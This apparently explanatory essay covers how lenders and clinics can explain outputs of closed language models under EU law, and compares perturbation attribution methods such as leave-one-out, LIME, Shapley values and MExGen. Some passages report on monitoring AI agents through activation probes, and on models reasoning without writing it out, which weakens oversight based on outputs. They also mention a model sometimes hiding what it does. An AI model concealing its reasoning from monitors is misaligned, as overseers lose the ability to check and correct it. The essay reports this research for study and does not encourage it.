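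The AI Act regulates aviation through the EU's existing safety law rather than applying Articles 13 and 14 directly to airliners. It amends the EU's main aviation regulation so that the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain detailed rules, while respecting the industry's own systems of certification and supervision. The July 2026 regulation extended this duty to more parts of aviation law and made the amendments apply from 27 July 2026. An engineer who wants to know why a model flagged a turbine blade, and the model's supplier, will both have to check those detailed rules for any requirements to explain its output.

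### One refused loan

Suppose an Irish lender uses a closed model to assess applications for car loans. A woman asks for €8,000. She takes home €2,300 a month, pays €950 in rent, has been in her job for eight months and missed two phone bills last year. The lender's software sends these facts and the lending policy to the model, which returns "refuse". A loan officer glances at the screen and confirms the refusal. The woman then asks the lender why it refused her the loan.

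She can rely on the credit directive, through Irish law, because the assessment involved automated processing. She can probably rely on the GDPR too, if the officer drew strongly on the model's answer. Under both, the lender owes her the explanation. The model's provider usually owes her nothing directly, because it handles her data on the lender's behalf. However, it holds much of the evidence:

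| Evidence about the refusal | Does the lender have it? | Does the model's provider have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Her application and credit record | Yes | Only what the lender sent, if the provider keeps it |
| The instructions and lending policy in the prompt | Yes | Only if it keeps prompts |
| What the loan officer saw and did | Yes, if the lender records it | No |
| Details of changes to the model | Only what the provider discloses | Yes |
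| The model's full reasoning text, if it wrote any | Usually not | Yes, if the provider keeps it |
| Weights and activations | No | It has the weights and could record activations |

The lender can still check her data for errors, tell her what part the model played, and send the application again with one fact changed. Suppose it runs each version 20 times, and the model refuses the original application every time. The model approves 18 times with her pay changed to €2,700, 19 times with the missed bills removed, and never with her time in the job changed from eight months to three years.

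The lender could now tell her that it would probably have approved the loan if she had earned €2,700 a month, or if she had paid both phone bills. This is close to what the Court of Justice had in mind, and she can act on it. But the tests apply to her case only if the provider still offers the version of the model that assessed her.

The tests might also show that the model would approve the loan if only the borrower's address were different. The credit directive requires the lender to assess her using relevant and accurate information about her income, expenses and other financial circumstances, so a decision that depends on her street may be unlawful. It may also conceal discrimination by ethnicity. The lender therefore has a reason not to run this test. The borrower would want to run it, but she has neither the prompt nor access to the lender's system.

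An American lender would have to tell the applicant more than what would have changed its decision. Suppose every applicant starts with 100 points and needs 70 to get a loan. She loses 25 for missed bills and 13 for her pay, leaving 62. Higher pay alone would bring her to 75 and get her the loan, so a notice saying that would be accurate. But the missed bills took more points, and a notice that left them out would omit a principal reason for the refusal.

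The position changes if a company sells a finished credit score instead of access to a general model. Dun & Bradstreet produced the score itself, so it had a duty to explain the score and the evidence to do so. A lender that builds its own assessment tool on someone else's model has the same duty but lacks most of the evidence it needs.

That lender may also have duties under the AI Act. A company that turns a general-purpose system into a credit scorer can become the provider of a high-risk system, and must then meet Articles 13 and 14 itself. Article 25 requires the original provider to cooperate and give reasonable technical access, unless that provider has clearly ruled out high-risk uses of its system. The article also requires suppliers of parts of a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information and access they will provide.

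The 2026 amendments introduce fines for breaching these duties, but the EU also postponed Article 25. Even once it applies, "reasonable" access may not include a record of what happened inside the model when it assessed a particular borrower.

Regulators have more power than the lender to obtain information. The GDPR lets data protection authorities demand the information they need from controllers and from companies that process data on their behalf. The amended AI Act lets the EU's AI Office order companies to provide access to their systems and explain them, but this power mainly covers systems built by the company that developed the underlying model, or by another company in the same group. National authorities generally remain responsible for a tool that a lender builds on another company's model.

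### Scoring explanation methods against the AI Act

Lenders and other deployers often can't get evidence from inside the model, so they need to know which outside methods might satisfy the law. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) scored ten widely used methods against the EU AI Act. They first worked out which properties each provision requires of an explanation. On their reading, an explanation under Article 86 must name every factor that influenced the output and no others, stay stable under small changes to the input, and be short. The technical documentation that providers must prepare for regulators has to be complete and detailed but needn't be short.

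The team then rated each of the ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties. ChatGPT produced the first estimates, and the team checked them against published research and changed every one. The ratings are meaningful only for comparing these ten methods with each other. For each provision, the team excluded methods of the wrong kind, such as those that give only a global explanation when the law requires a local one. It then averaged the relevant ratings, giving full weight to properties it judged mandatory and less to the others.

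SHAP came first for Article 86. It divides the output among the parts of the input by measuring what each part adds to different combinations of the others. Its ratings, divided by five, give 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for brevity, so its overall score is:

(1.0 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.8

LIME scores 0.4 by the same formula. DiCE, which searches for counterfactuals, scores about 0.67 because its answers are faithful and brief but can vary between runs.

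Sovrano and colleagues state that the scores don't prove compliance, and the second-placed method shows why. Anchors, which produces short if-then rules, scored 0.68 despite getting the lowest possible rating for stability, which the team regards as mandatory under Article 86. The brevity of its rules raised its average, but a court that considered stability mandatory wouldn't accept a short explanation as a substitute. The team showed that moderately changing the legal weights didn't affect the rankings, but it didn't vary the ratings, which are more doubtful than the weights.

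Even SHAP's lead is less useful for closed language models than it looks. Its top marks for faithfulness apply only when the user calculates the exact values, and Sovrano and colleagues warn that approximations can be less faithful. An exact calculation needs the model's output for every combination of the input's parts. An application with ten entries has 1,024 combinations, which a lender could feasibly test. A prompt with 40 sentences has more than a trillion, which would take about 35 years at a thousand queries a second. Users therefore have to approximate for long prompts, and SHAP's top marks don't cover those approximations.

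### Would a justification be better?

Górski thinks that lenders who rely on such methods create a "regulatory fiction", in which they formally comply but the borrower learns nothing she can use. Engineers designed these methods to find faults in models. In his earlier experiments, lawyers didn't know what to make of passages that software had marked as important. A borrower is unlikely to make more sense of being told that her age contributed 40% to a refusal.

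Górski would instead give her a *justification*: the facts of her case, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument leading from them to the decision. He compares this with what people expect from a judge, who has to give reasons that the parties can dispute but doesn't have to say which neurons fired. A judge who relies on an expert can't just report that the expert decided the case, and Górski thinks a bank relying on a credit score should meet a similar standard.

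Górski is right that a list of weights is a poor answer to a refused borrower, but the law can require a better one. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice rejected bare formulas and suggested telling people what change in their data would have altered the result. Górski's paper doesn't discuss this case. Such an explanation is technical in his sense, because the lender gets it by testing the model, but it is also easy to understand, and the borrower can use it.

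The best reply to Górski is that a justification can be a fiction too. If the woman was refused because of her address, a letter about her income, her missed bills and the lending policy could be true in every sentence and still leave out the real reason. A judge's reasons can also be rationalisations, but a trial is hard to rerun with one fact changed. The lender can rerun the model this way in a few minutes, so it has less excuse for giving untested reasons.

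Górski could answer that the model's reasons stop mattering once an employee has decided the case afresh and can defend the decision. That is fair for one borrower, provided the employee really starts again from the file. But most people who get a convincing letter won't ask for a review, and if the model keeps marking down applicants from the same streets, it will keep rejecting them for a reason that none of the letters mention.

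## The argument for explaining a closed model from its inputs and outputs

A lender that builds its assessment tool on another company's model may have to explain a refusal without ever seeing the weights. The usual case for outside methods starts from people in this position:

1. Some people who use language models in high-stakes work have to explain individual outputs.
2. The models they use are closed.
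3. They therefore can't run methods that read a model's gradients or activations.
4. They can run model-agnostic methods, which need only inputs and outputs.

So model-agnostic methods are the practical tool for them.

Calling the method practical means only that the lender can start using it immediately. The results could still be too inaccurate for a refused borrower or a coroner. The lender could also decide not to use a language model for decisions it can't explain well enough. The argument leaves this option out because it considers only people who already use one.

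For lenders, the law largely settles that individual outputs need explaining. In medicine, a nurse using a well-tested triage tool still has to decide which answers to doubt, and an investigator may still have to reconstruct a death, although someone who holds Holm's Validation View would say that such a tool doesn't need an explanation for every message. It is easier to question whether these people need a closed model than whether they need explanations.

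### Models that people can read

Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that organisations should use models people can understand directly, instead of fitting explanations to models they can't. An explanation that matched the original model everywhere could replace it, and any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. For example, a simple formula that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about the model in one case out of ten.

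Even a formula that always agreed with the model might use different factors. In the American crime data that Rudin discusses, age and criminal history correlate with race. A formula based on race could therefore closely match the predictions of a model that used only age and criminal history. Explaining the model with that formula would mislead a defendant into thinking it predicted his arrest because he was black. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether someone will reoffend. This is a serious objection to fitting a formula to past cases. It is a weaker objection to changing one input and rerunning the model, because changing only the defendant's race would have no effect on a model that didn't use it.

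People often reply that readable models are less accurate. According to Rudin, this is usually untrue when the data form a table with meaningful columns. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but on data from Broward County in Florida, three rules did about as well. They predict an arrest within two years if the person is:

- a man aged 18 to 20
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences
- anyone with more than three previous offences.

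An algorithm found these rules by making this total as small as possible:

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

λ sets the penalty for complexity. If it is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when that rule cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Short models also give staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

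Rudin's argument applies to the Irish lender. The woman's application consisted of her pay, rent, months in the job and missed bills. A points card could score all four and would also show the reasons for any refusal. Rudin suggested banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs as well, or at least making organisations report how well interpretable models perform. Under either rule, the lender would have trouble defending its use of a language model.

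Someone can define features for a patient's message even though it doesn't arrive as a table. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid from messy records that included engineers' free-text notes. The most accurate models were simple ones that used meaningful features the team had developed over several rounds of work. The performance of different algorithms on the same fixed data had differed by at most 1%, so most of the improvement came from understanding the data better.

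A clinic could use a language model for this step. The model would read the message and record on a form that the patient has one swollen leg, is breathless on the stairs and has started a new pill. A scorecard would then add up the points. The nurse could check each entry against the message and see exactly how the scorecard combined the entries. He still wouldn't know why the model ticked a particular box, but he could spot a mistake on the form more easily than a mistake in an overall verdict.

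The scorecard, however, ignores anything its designers didn't think of. If a patient mentions in passing that she has given up on her insulin, and the form has no box for that, it doesn't affect her score. A model that reads the whole message might catch it. Rudin's evidence on accuracy doesn't settle which system would miss fewer emergencies, because it mostly concerns data that already have meaningful columns. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* says that readable models can't adequately handle many real problems, and cites an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever gives the best results on average, even if it is opaque. That argument would be hard to answer if the scorecard missed more blood clots than the model did.

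*No silver bullet* points out that readable models can also need explaining, and adds that nobody has a rigorous definition of an interpretable model. Rudin's three rules show why even a readable model can need explaining. For a 30-year-old man with more than three offences, a computer working down the list checks his age and sex before it reaches the rule about offences. But anyone with more than three offences gets the same prediction at any age, so a printout of every check would wrongly suggest that his age mattered, although with only three rules a person can work this out in a minute.

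### Open-weight models

A clinic that needs a language model could choose an *open-weight* one, whose developer publishes the weights. Anyone with suitable machines can then run the model, keep a copy and read its activations. In late 2026, the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the best closed ones. This gap may not matter for sorting messages, and the clinic can test this by comparing both kinds on messages its doctors have already judged.

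Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, say that researchers generally shouldn't choose a closed model just because of its reported performance. That is sound advice, but a clinic would have a good reason to prefer a closed model if it caught more emergencies in the clinic's own comparison. Running an open model also takes expertise and computing power. Companies will host one cheaply, and some publicly supported services let researchers read activations for free, but the clinic would need to be sure it could lawfully send them patients' messages.

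*Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026), a paper from the bank Barclays, studies the activations of two open-weight models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, working as *agents*. An agent works through a task in steps and can call outside tools, for example to look up a company's accounts or place a trade. Tatsat and Shater wanted to use the activations to predict, before each step, whether the agent needed a tool and how risky its next action would be.

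They recorded the model's activations just before each step and averaged them over the last 32 tokens. A second network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, converted the result into a long list of features, most of them zero, which people can try to label. A simple formula then turned the features z into a probability that the step required a tool:

p = σ(w·z + b)

Here w gives each feature a weight, b is a constant, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. A similar formula rated the risk of the next action as low, medium or high.

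The tool predictions were right 75% of the time for GPT-OSS and 71% for Gemma, when guessing would have been right about half the time. The risk ratings were right 90% and 89% of the time, but most actions were low-risk, and the published counts imply that always answering "low" would have scored 89% and 87%. The ratings were still useful for finding dangerous actions, since they correctly identified 49 of the 69 high-risk ones for GPT-OSS.

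It is less clear that the features explain anything. Tatsat and Shater got more accurate predictions from the raw activations, but kept the features because auditors could inspect them. Some of the labels would puzzle an auditor, though. The features that best predicted risk for GPT-OSS included ones for passwords, notable figures and overcoming challenges. Setting the ten strongest tool-need features to zero changed four out of ten of the formula's predictions, but the experiment didn't test whether the agent would have acted differently. Mannix (2026), in *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue*, calls the system a "research setup".

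*Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, by Fomin, David and LeVi, reports three negative results for similar attempts to predict harmful behaviour from a model's internals. As the title suggests, a formula may detect that a conversation is about passwords, which anyone could learn by reading the prompt, without detecting what the model is about to do.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. Anthropic's team has also shifted from trying to understand models completely to work that can help with safety soon. So a clinic that switches to an open-weights model can look inside it, but shouldn't expect to find a reliable explanation of why the model marked one patient's message "urgent".

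However, methods that don't look inside the model may be becoming less effective. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic is increasingly worried about relying on models' outputs and written reasoning to catch problems, because models may do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This mainly affects methods that rely on the model's written reasoning. Deleting a sentence from the input and rerunning the model still shows whether that sentence affected the answer, even if the model writes no reasoning.

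### What closed models return

According to *Rogue AI agents and the call for white box monitoring*, a post by one of the Barclays researchers, OpenAI monitors its models' internal activity at every token. Customers have to rely on the provider for this kind of check.

Customers can often get only a few log-probabilities from a closed model, and even those may be unavailable with the settings a clinic would want. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both long withdrawn, that returned all the output probabilities or the probability of whichever token the user chose.

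OpenAI's current models generate internal reasoning tokens before they answer. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the error GPT-5 models return when asked for log-probabilities: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another user reports getting log-probabilities from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 by switching reasoning off, but says the list came back empty when the model had to answer in a fixed format. A clinic would probably want reasoning for accuracy and a fixed format so its software could read the label. With those models, it would have had to give up both in order to measure how close the probability of "urgent" was to that of "routine".

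In 2025, Anthropic's API returned no log-probabilities. Google's own interface returned them for some Gemini models, but its OpenAI-compatible version did not, according to a forum thread, *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*. A clinic whose provider returns none can still estimate how likely the model is to give each answer by repeating the request and counting the answers, but this costs more and is less precise.

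Customers usually see only a summary of the model's reasoning, and sometimes no summary at all. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, someone who appears to be on OpenAI's staff confirms that the o3 model sometimes omitted the summary, especially when the request included tools. By contrast, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss gives users the full reasoning text, as a user notes in *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*.

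The customer may also be testing more than a language model, because a closed product may combine one with hidden instructions, filters, web search and other components. If the clinic deletes a sentence from the input and the answer changes, the cause may be a filter. Michaelov and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem, and it is serious for scientists studying language models. It matters less to the nurse, who wants to know why the product returned "urgent", whichever part was responsible. But the provider can change the other components without changing the model, and that could matter a great deal to the nurse.

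### When the model changes or disappears

An explanation made by changing the input compares two outputs from the same model. Suppose f(x) is the share of "urgent" answers that the clinic's model gave for a patient's message, and x′ is the same message without the sentence about the stairs. The effect of the sentence is f(x) − f(x′). Now suppose the provider replaces the model with a new one, g, before anyone has tested the shorter message. The clinic still has f(x) in its records, but it can only run g. If it compares the old result with a new one, it gets:

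f(x) − g(x′) = [f(x) − f(x′)] + [f(x′) − g(x′)]

The first bracket is the effect of the sentence, and the second is the effect of changing the model. The clinic can't separate them. If the old model answered "urgent" every time with the sentence about the stairs, and the new one answers "urgent" in 40% of runs without it, the sentence seems to have an effect of 0.6. But the old model might have answered "urgent" 95% of the time without the sentence, in which case the true effect was 0.05.

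The clinic could run both versions of the message through the new model, but that would explain only the new model. Even if both models answer "urgent" to the original message, one may do so because of the breathlessness and the other because of the pill.

Closed models' answers have changed substantially within a few months. In a test cited by Michaelov and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to say whether numbers were prime, and accuracy changed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime, so the models may only have changed which answer they tended to give. That would make the result weak evidence about mathematical ability, but an explanation of the March model's answers would still have been wrong about the June model. Both versions have since disappeared from the API, so nobody can rerun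 the test on them.

Some model names identify a fixed version by its date, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. Others are only labels that the provider can point at different models. OpenAI's *Changelog* gives an example: requests for "gpt-5.6" go to a model called "gpt-5.6-sol". A name like "gpt-6.1-sol" has no date, so it doesn't tell a customer whether the model behind it has changed. Fixed versions don't last long either. These dates come from OpenAI's page of planned shutdowns:

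| Version | Notice given | Shutdown | Age at shutdown, from the date in its name |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 29 months |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 21 months |
| gpt-5-2025-08-07 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
| gpt-5.1-2025-11-13 | 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 16 months |

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires faster action, but it gave three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. It may withdraw preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. Some customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity.

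In 2025, Anthropic promised in its documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. In November of that year, it also committed to keeping the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Anthropic could therefore rerun an old case if it chose to, but this commitment doesn't give former customers the right to use the weights.

These lifetimes are short compared with the time over which people may need a decision explained. A car loan often lasts five years, and an inquest or a negligence claim can begin long after a patient's death. Michaelov and colleagues say that providers could solve much of the problem by letting customers choose an exact version, keeping old versions available for a reasonable period and giving trustworthy assurances that they had done so. Michaelov and colleagues know of no provider that does all three.

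The lender can protect itself by testing each refusal on the day it happens and storing the results. If an application contains four facts, running the original and four changed versions 20 times each takes 100 requests. A prompt with 40 sentences would take 820, which is still feasible for decisions that matter. The lender can also resubmit a fixed set of old applications every week to check for unannounced changes to the model. Different answers would be a warning, but identical answers wouldn't prove that the model was the same.

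Stored test results cover only what someone thought to test. If the lender never tested the effect of the woman's address, and her lawyer asks about it after the model is no longer available, nobody can run the test. With an open-weight model, the lender could have kept a copy and run it then, provided it had also recorded the software and settings. For people who may have to defend a decision years later, being able to run new tests seems a stronger reason to choose open weights than being able to read activations.

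### Access by agreement

Providers refuse most people access to their models' activations, but they can make exceptions.

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors need such exceptions. An auditor who can only send queries may get misleading results and can't study a system's components separately. They also considered explanations based on queries alone often unreliable. They wanted auditors to see the weights and activations, along with documents and data showing how the developer built and tested the model. Their argument is about whether outside methods are adequate for audits, so it doesn't refute the claim that such methods are the practical choice for a clinic. It does suggest that clinics should want somebody else to have deeper access.

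Two providers have since moved in this direction. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had received access similar to an employee's. The company compared them to bank examiners who work inside the bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

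An ordinary hospital or bank is unlikely to get the same terms, because a provider can supervise a handful of specialist evaluators much more easily than thousands of customers with access to its most valuable secrets. Most hospitals also have nobody who could interpret the activations. These arrangements mainly help outsiders judge whether a model or a company is safe in general. A hospital might learn from a METR report that a model sometimes hides what it is doing, but the nurse wouldn't learn why the model marked one message "urgent".

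A large bank has more bargaining power than a clinic and could try to negotiate narrower terms, such as a fixed model version, a retirement date that allows for the length of its loans, and a promise to rerun disputed cases on the preserved weights. Hospitals could ask for similar terms as a group and jointly pay an evaluator to examine the model on medical cases. The evaluator could work on the provider's servers, as in Casper and colleagues' "de facto white-box" arrangement. Until customers can get such terms, most will have to work with the inputs they send and the text that comes back.

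## Scoring the parts of a prompt by changing them

Researchers call a deliberate change to a model's input a *perturbation*. According to *RoPE-LIME* (2026), perturbing the input and comparing the answers has become the main way to explain models available only through an API.

Suppose a patient writes to the clinic and the model returns "urgent". The nurse wants to know about three parts of the message:

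- A: "crushing chest pain"
- B: "pain spreading to the left arm"
- C: the patient's name.

To score them, the clinic goes through five steps:

1. Split the message into units, which can be words, phrases, sentences or paragraphs. Here there are three units.
2. Make new versions of the message, each with some units deleted or replaced.
3. Send every version to the model. Answers vary, so send each version several times, say ten.
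4. Turn the answers into a number with a scalarizer. For a label, the share of "urgent" answers will do.
5. Combine the numbers into a score for each unit.

Suppose the model answers "urgent" nine times in ten if the message contains A or B or both, and one time in ten if it contains neither. The name makes no difference. Under this rule, both symptoms matter and either is enough. The clinic doesn't know the rule, so it has to infer it from the answers, and the result depends on the calculation it uses.

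### Calculating the scores

Write f(S) for the share of "urgent" answers when the message contains only the units in S, and N for the full set of units. Leave-one-out deletes one unit at a time:

score(i) = f(N) − f(N without i)

Deleting the chest pain leaves the arm pain, so the share stays at 0.9 and the chest pain scores 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. The arm pain and the name also score 0. These scores are correct, but they show only that no single deletion would have changed the share. A nurse who concluded that the model ignored the chest pain would be badly wrong.

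The clinic could avoid the problem by treating the two symptoms as one unit. Deleting that unit cuts the share to 0.1, so the unit scores 0.8. But somebody has to notice that the symptoms belong together, which is harder when a referral letter mentions one on the first page and the other on the fourth.

LIME's variations of the message each delete a different combination of units, and the simple formula it fits to the results is called a *surrogate*. Let zₖᵢ be 1 if version k of the message keeps unit i, and 0 if it doesn't. LIME chooses the numbers b₀, b₁, b₂ and so on that make this total as small as possible:

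Σₖ πₖ × [f(Sₖ) − (b₀ + Σᵢ bᵢzₖᵢ)]²

The first sum runs over all the versions. The weight πₖ is usually larger for versions closer to the original, and b₁, b₂ and the rest are the units' scores. LIME often adds a penalty that keeps most of the scores at zero, so the explanation stays short.

If the clinic tests all eight combinations of its three units and weights them equally, the best fit is 0.3 + 0.4a + 0.4b, where a is 1 if the message contains the chest pain, b is 1 if it contains the arm pain, and each is otherwise 0. The scores are 0.4, 0.4 and 0, which is much more informative than three zeros. But for the full message the formula predicts a share of 1.1, which is impossible, because it adds the two effects. In the real model, adding the second symptom doesn't change the share once the first is present.

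The scores also depend on which versions go into the fit. If the clinic uses only the full message and the three single deletions, the share is always 0.9 and all the scores are zero. If it uses every version except the one with all three units deleted, the scores become 0.3, 0.3 and −0.1. The name then seems to count against "urgent", but only because the formula can't represent "either symptom is enough", and some of the resulting error ends up in the name's score. The clinic might then investigate a bias that the model doesn't have.

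*Shapley values*, the scores behind SHAP, come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. To calculate the value for the chest pain, imagine starting with an empty message and adding the three units in a random order. The Shapley value is the average change in the share at the moment the chest pain goes in. If it goes in before the arm pain, it raises the share from 0.1 to 0.9. If it goes in afterwards, nothing changes. Each happens in three of the six possible orders, so the value is 0.8 × 1/2 = 0.4. The arm pain also gets 0.4, and the name gets 0. For n units, the general formula is:

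φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of units that doesn't contain unit i, and |S| is the number of units in S. The fraction is the proportion of orderings in which exactly the units in S come before i.

*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) sets out the conditions that make Shapley values attractive. The scores add up to the difference between the full message and an empty one, which here is 0.8. Units that always have the same effect get the same score, and a unit that never has an effect gets zero. Leave-one-out meets the last two conditions, but its scores needn't add up to that difference.

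Yet Shapley values can hide something the nurse needs to know. Imagine a second model that answers "urgent" nine times in ten only if the message contains *both* symptoms, and one time in ten otherwise. The scores for the chest pain, the arm pain and the name would be:

| Method | Either symptom is enough | Both symptoms are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.8, 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.4, 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0.4, 0 |
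| Linear fit to all eight versions | 0.4, 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0.4, 0 |

The Shapley values are the same for both models, although the first would usually have answered "urgent" without the chest pain and the second usually wouldn't. Leave-one-out scores differ between them. These scores need no extra calls if the clinic has already tested every combination, so there is little reason not to report them with the Shapley values. General theorems further limit what attributions can establish.

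### Units that matter together

The Shapley values are the same because they leave out the *interaction* between the symptoms. An exact formula for each model would include it as a separate term:

either is enough: f = 0.1 + 0.8a + 0.8b − 0.8ab

both are needed: f = 0.1 + 0.8ab

A negative interaction means that the symptoms are redundant, and a positive one means that they work together. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to find such interactions in long inputs. The method hides random combinations of units, records the model's output for each, and fits a large set of small decision trees to the results. It then extracts the strongest terms, including interactions, from the trees.

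ProxySPEX needs fewer model runs because its trees can build up from small groups of units to larger ones. This works because, in language models, if three units matter together, pairs of them usually matter too. An earlier method, SPEX, needed about 20,000 model runs for an input with 100 units, and ProxySPEX matched its accuracy with about a tenth as many.

Butler and colleagues tested accuracy by predicting the model's output on combinations they hadn't used before. ProxySPEX did roughly 15% to 25% better than a linear fit. Butler and colleagues also cite earlier work in which predictions from SHAP's scores did worse than always guessing the average. Shapley values can do poorly on this test, even though Sovrano and colleagues gave exact Shapley values the top score for faithfulness, because they divide up one output and needn't predict any others. In the clinic's example, adding them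 to the empty message's 0.1 gives the right share for the full message. For a message with one symptom, the same method gives 0.5, but the true share is 0.9.

ProxySPEX would suit a clinic that suspects long referral letters contain redundant information. However, its tests on language models used either the models' internal scores or the probability the models assigned to the original answer, and an API that returns only text provides neither.

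### How many calls it takes

The clinic's three units have eight combinations, so collecting ten answers to each takes 80 calls. Twenty units have 1,048,576 combinations, which would take about 10.5 million calls. Leave-one-out on 20 units needs only the original message and 20 shortened ones, or 210 calls at ten answers each.

Other methods fall between these extremes. TokenSHAP estimates Shapley values from a random sample of combinations, according to *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026). If the clinic sampled 200 combinations and collected ten answers to each, it would make 2,000 calls. It could make the estimate more accurate by sampling more combinations.

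Naudot and colleagues describe an option that needs fewer model calls. It moves a small window along the text and calculates Shapley values inside it, leaving everything outside the window in place. This works if redundant units are close together. If the patient mentions chest pain in the first line and arm pain in the last, the two never share a window. Each then stays in the text when the other is removed, so both score zero, as they do with leave-one-out.

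### Turning longer answers into numbers

Many users want to explain why a model wrote a whole paragraph, which is harder than counting "urgent" answers. Suppose the model had replied, "Call an ambulance now. Do not drive yourself to hospital." The clinic would then need a scalarizer, a function that measures as a number how far each new reply departs from the original.

If the API can score text that the clinic supplies, the clinic doesn't need a new reply at all. It can use the average log-probability of the original advice, given the changed message. For an original answer y with L tokens and a changed message x′, this is:

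score = (1/L) × Σₜ log P(yₜ | earlier tokens of y, x′)

If deleting the mention of chest pain makes "ambulance" much less likely, the average falls. A word that becomes much less likely can drop off a list of the most likely tokens, so *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) assumes that this scalarizer needs scores for the whole vocabulary.

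*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) also relies on next-token probabilities. It treats a token in the prompt as unknown, so that any token in the vocabulary could take its place, because deleting the token would send the model an incomplete sentence.

With text alone, the clinic has to compare the new reply with the old one. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested several ways to do this:

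- An *embedding* model turns each reply into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning, and the scalarizer measures how similar the two lists are.
- BERTScore matches the individual words of the two replies by their meaning in context.
- BARTScore uses another language model to calculate how probable the old reply would be as a continuation of the new one.
- An inference model estimates how likely it is that one reply follows logically from the other.

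These measures don't reproduce the log-probability results very closely. On news summaries, their rankings of an article's parts had correlations of 0.43 to 0.58 with the log-probability rankings, where 1 would mean identical rankings. On a question-answering task, the correlations were 0.44 to 0.47. BERTScore and embedding similarity came closest on the summaries.

A general measure of similarity may also miss the differences that matter to the clinic. An embedding model may rate "Call an ambulance" and "There is no need to call an ambulance" as fairly similar, while a reply that gives the same advice in different words might look like a bigger change. To explain why the model recommended emergency care, the clinic would do better to check whether each reply recommends it and use the share of replies that do.

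### Splitting long documents in stages

Monteiro Paes and colleagues developed the MExGen framework for models that summarise documents or answer questions about them. They presented it at the 2025 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). MExGen first scores large units such as sentences. It then splits only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words and scores again.

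In one MExGen example, a model is asked where Beyoncé was born and given two sentences about her. It answers that she was born and raised in Houston. Without the second sentence, it replies that the text doesn't give her birthplace, so MExGen gives that sentence a high score. MExGen then divides the sentence into smaller pieces, such as "Born", "raised" and "in Houston", and tests those.

Suppose a document has 40 sentences of 20 words each. Leave-one-out on every word would require 801 versions of the document, while testing whole sentences first requires 41. If the clinic then splits only the highest-scoring sentence into words, it has 20 words and 39 sentences to test, which brings the total to 100.

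MExGen can use leave-one-out or one of two other methods, C-LIME and L-SHAP, for which the number of model calls grows in proportion to the number of units. C-LIME is a version of LIME that deletes only a few units at a time and makes about five or ten versions of the text per unit. Standard LIME makes thousands of versions, even for a short text. L-SHAP estimates Shapley values by deleting each unit together with its near neighbours. For 20 units, C-LIME would use 100 to 200 versions, or 1,000 to 2,000 calls if the clinic collected ten answers to each.

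The team compared these methods with PartitionSHAP, an existing tool that divides a text into spans and gives every token in a span the same score. For each method, they deleted units from the highest ranked down until a fifth of the text was gone, and plotted how far the output moved from the original as a *perturbation curve*. Deleting the important units first should change the output quickly, so a larger area under the curve is better.

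All three MExGen methods beat PartitionSHAP on seven of the eight combinations of dataset and model. The gap was widest when Llama-3-8B answered questions about short passages, with areas of 55 to 57 for MExGen and 38.5 for PartitionSHAP. PartitionSHAP did slightly better, with 33.2 to about 32, when Flan-UL2 summarised articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The team gave PartitionSHAP at least as many model runs as MExGen and, for models that returned only text, used the same scalarizer for both, so an unfair set-up doesn't seem to explain MExGen's better results.

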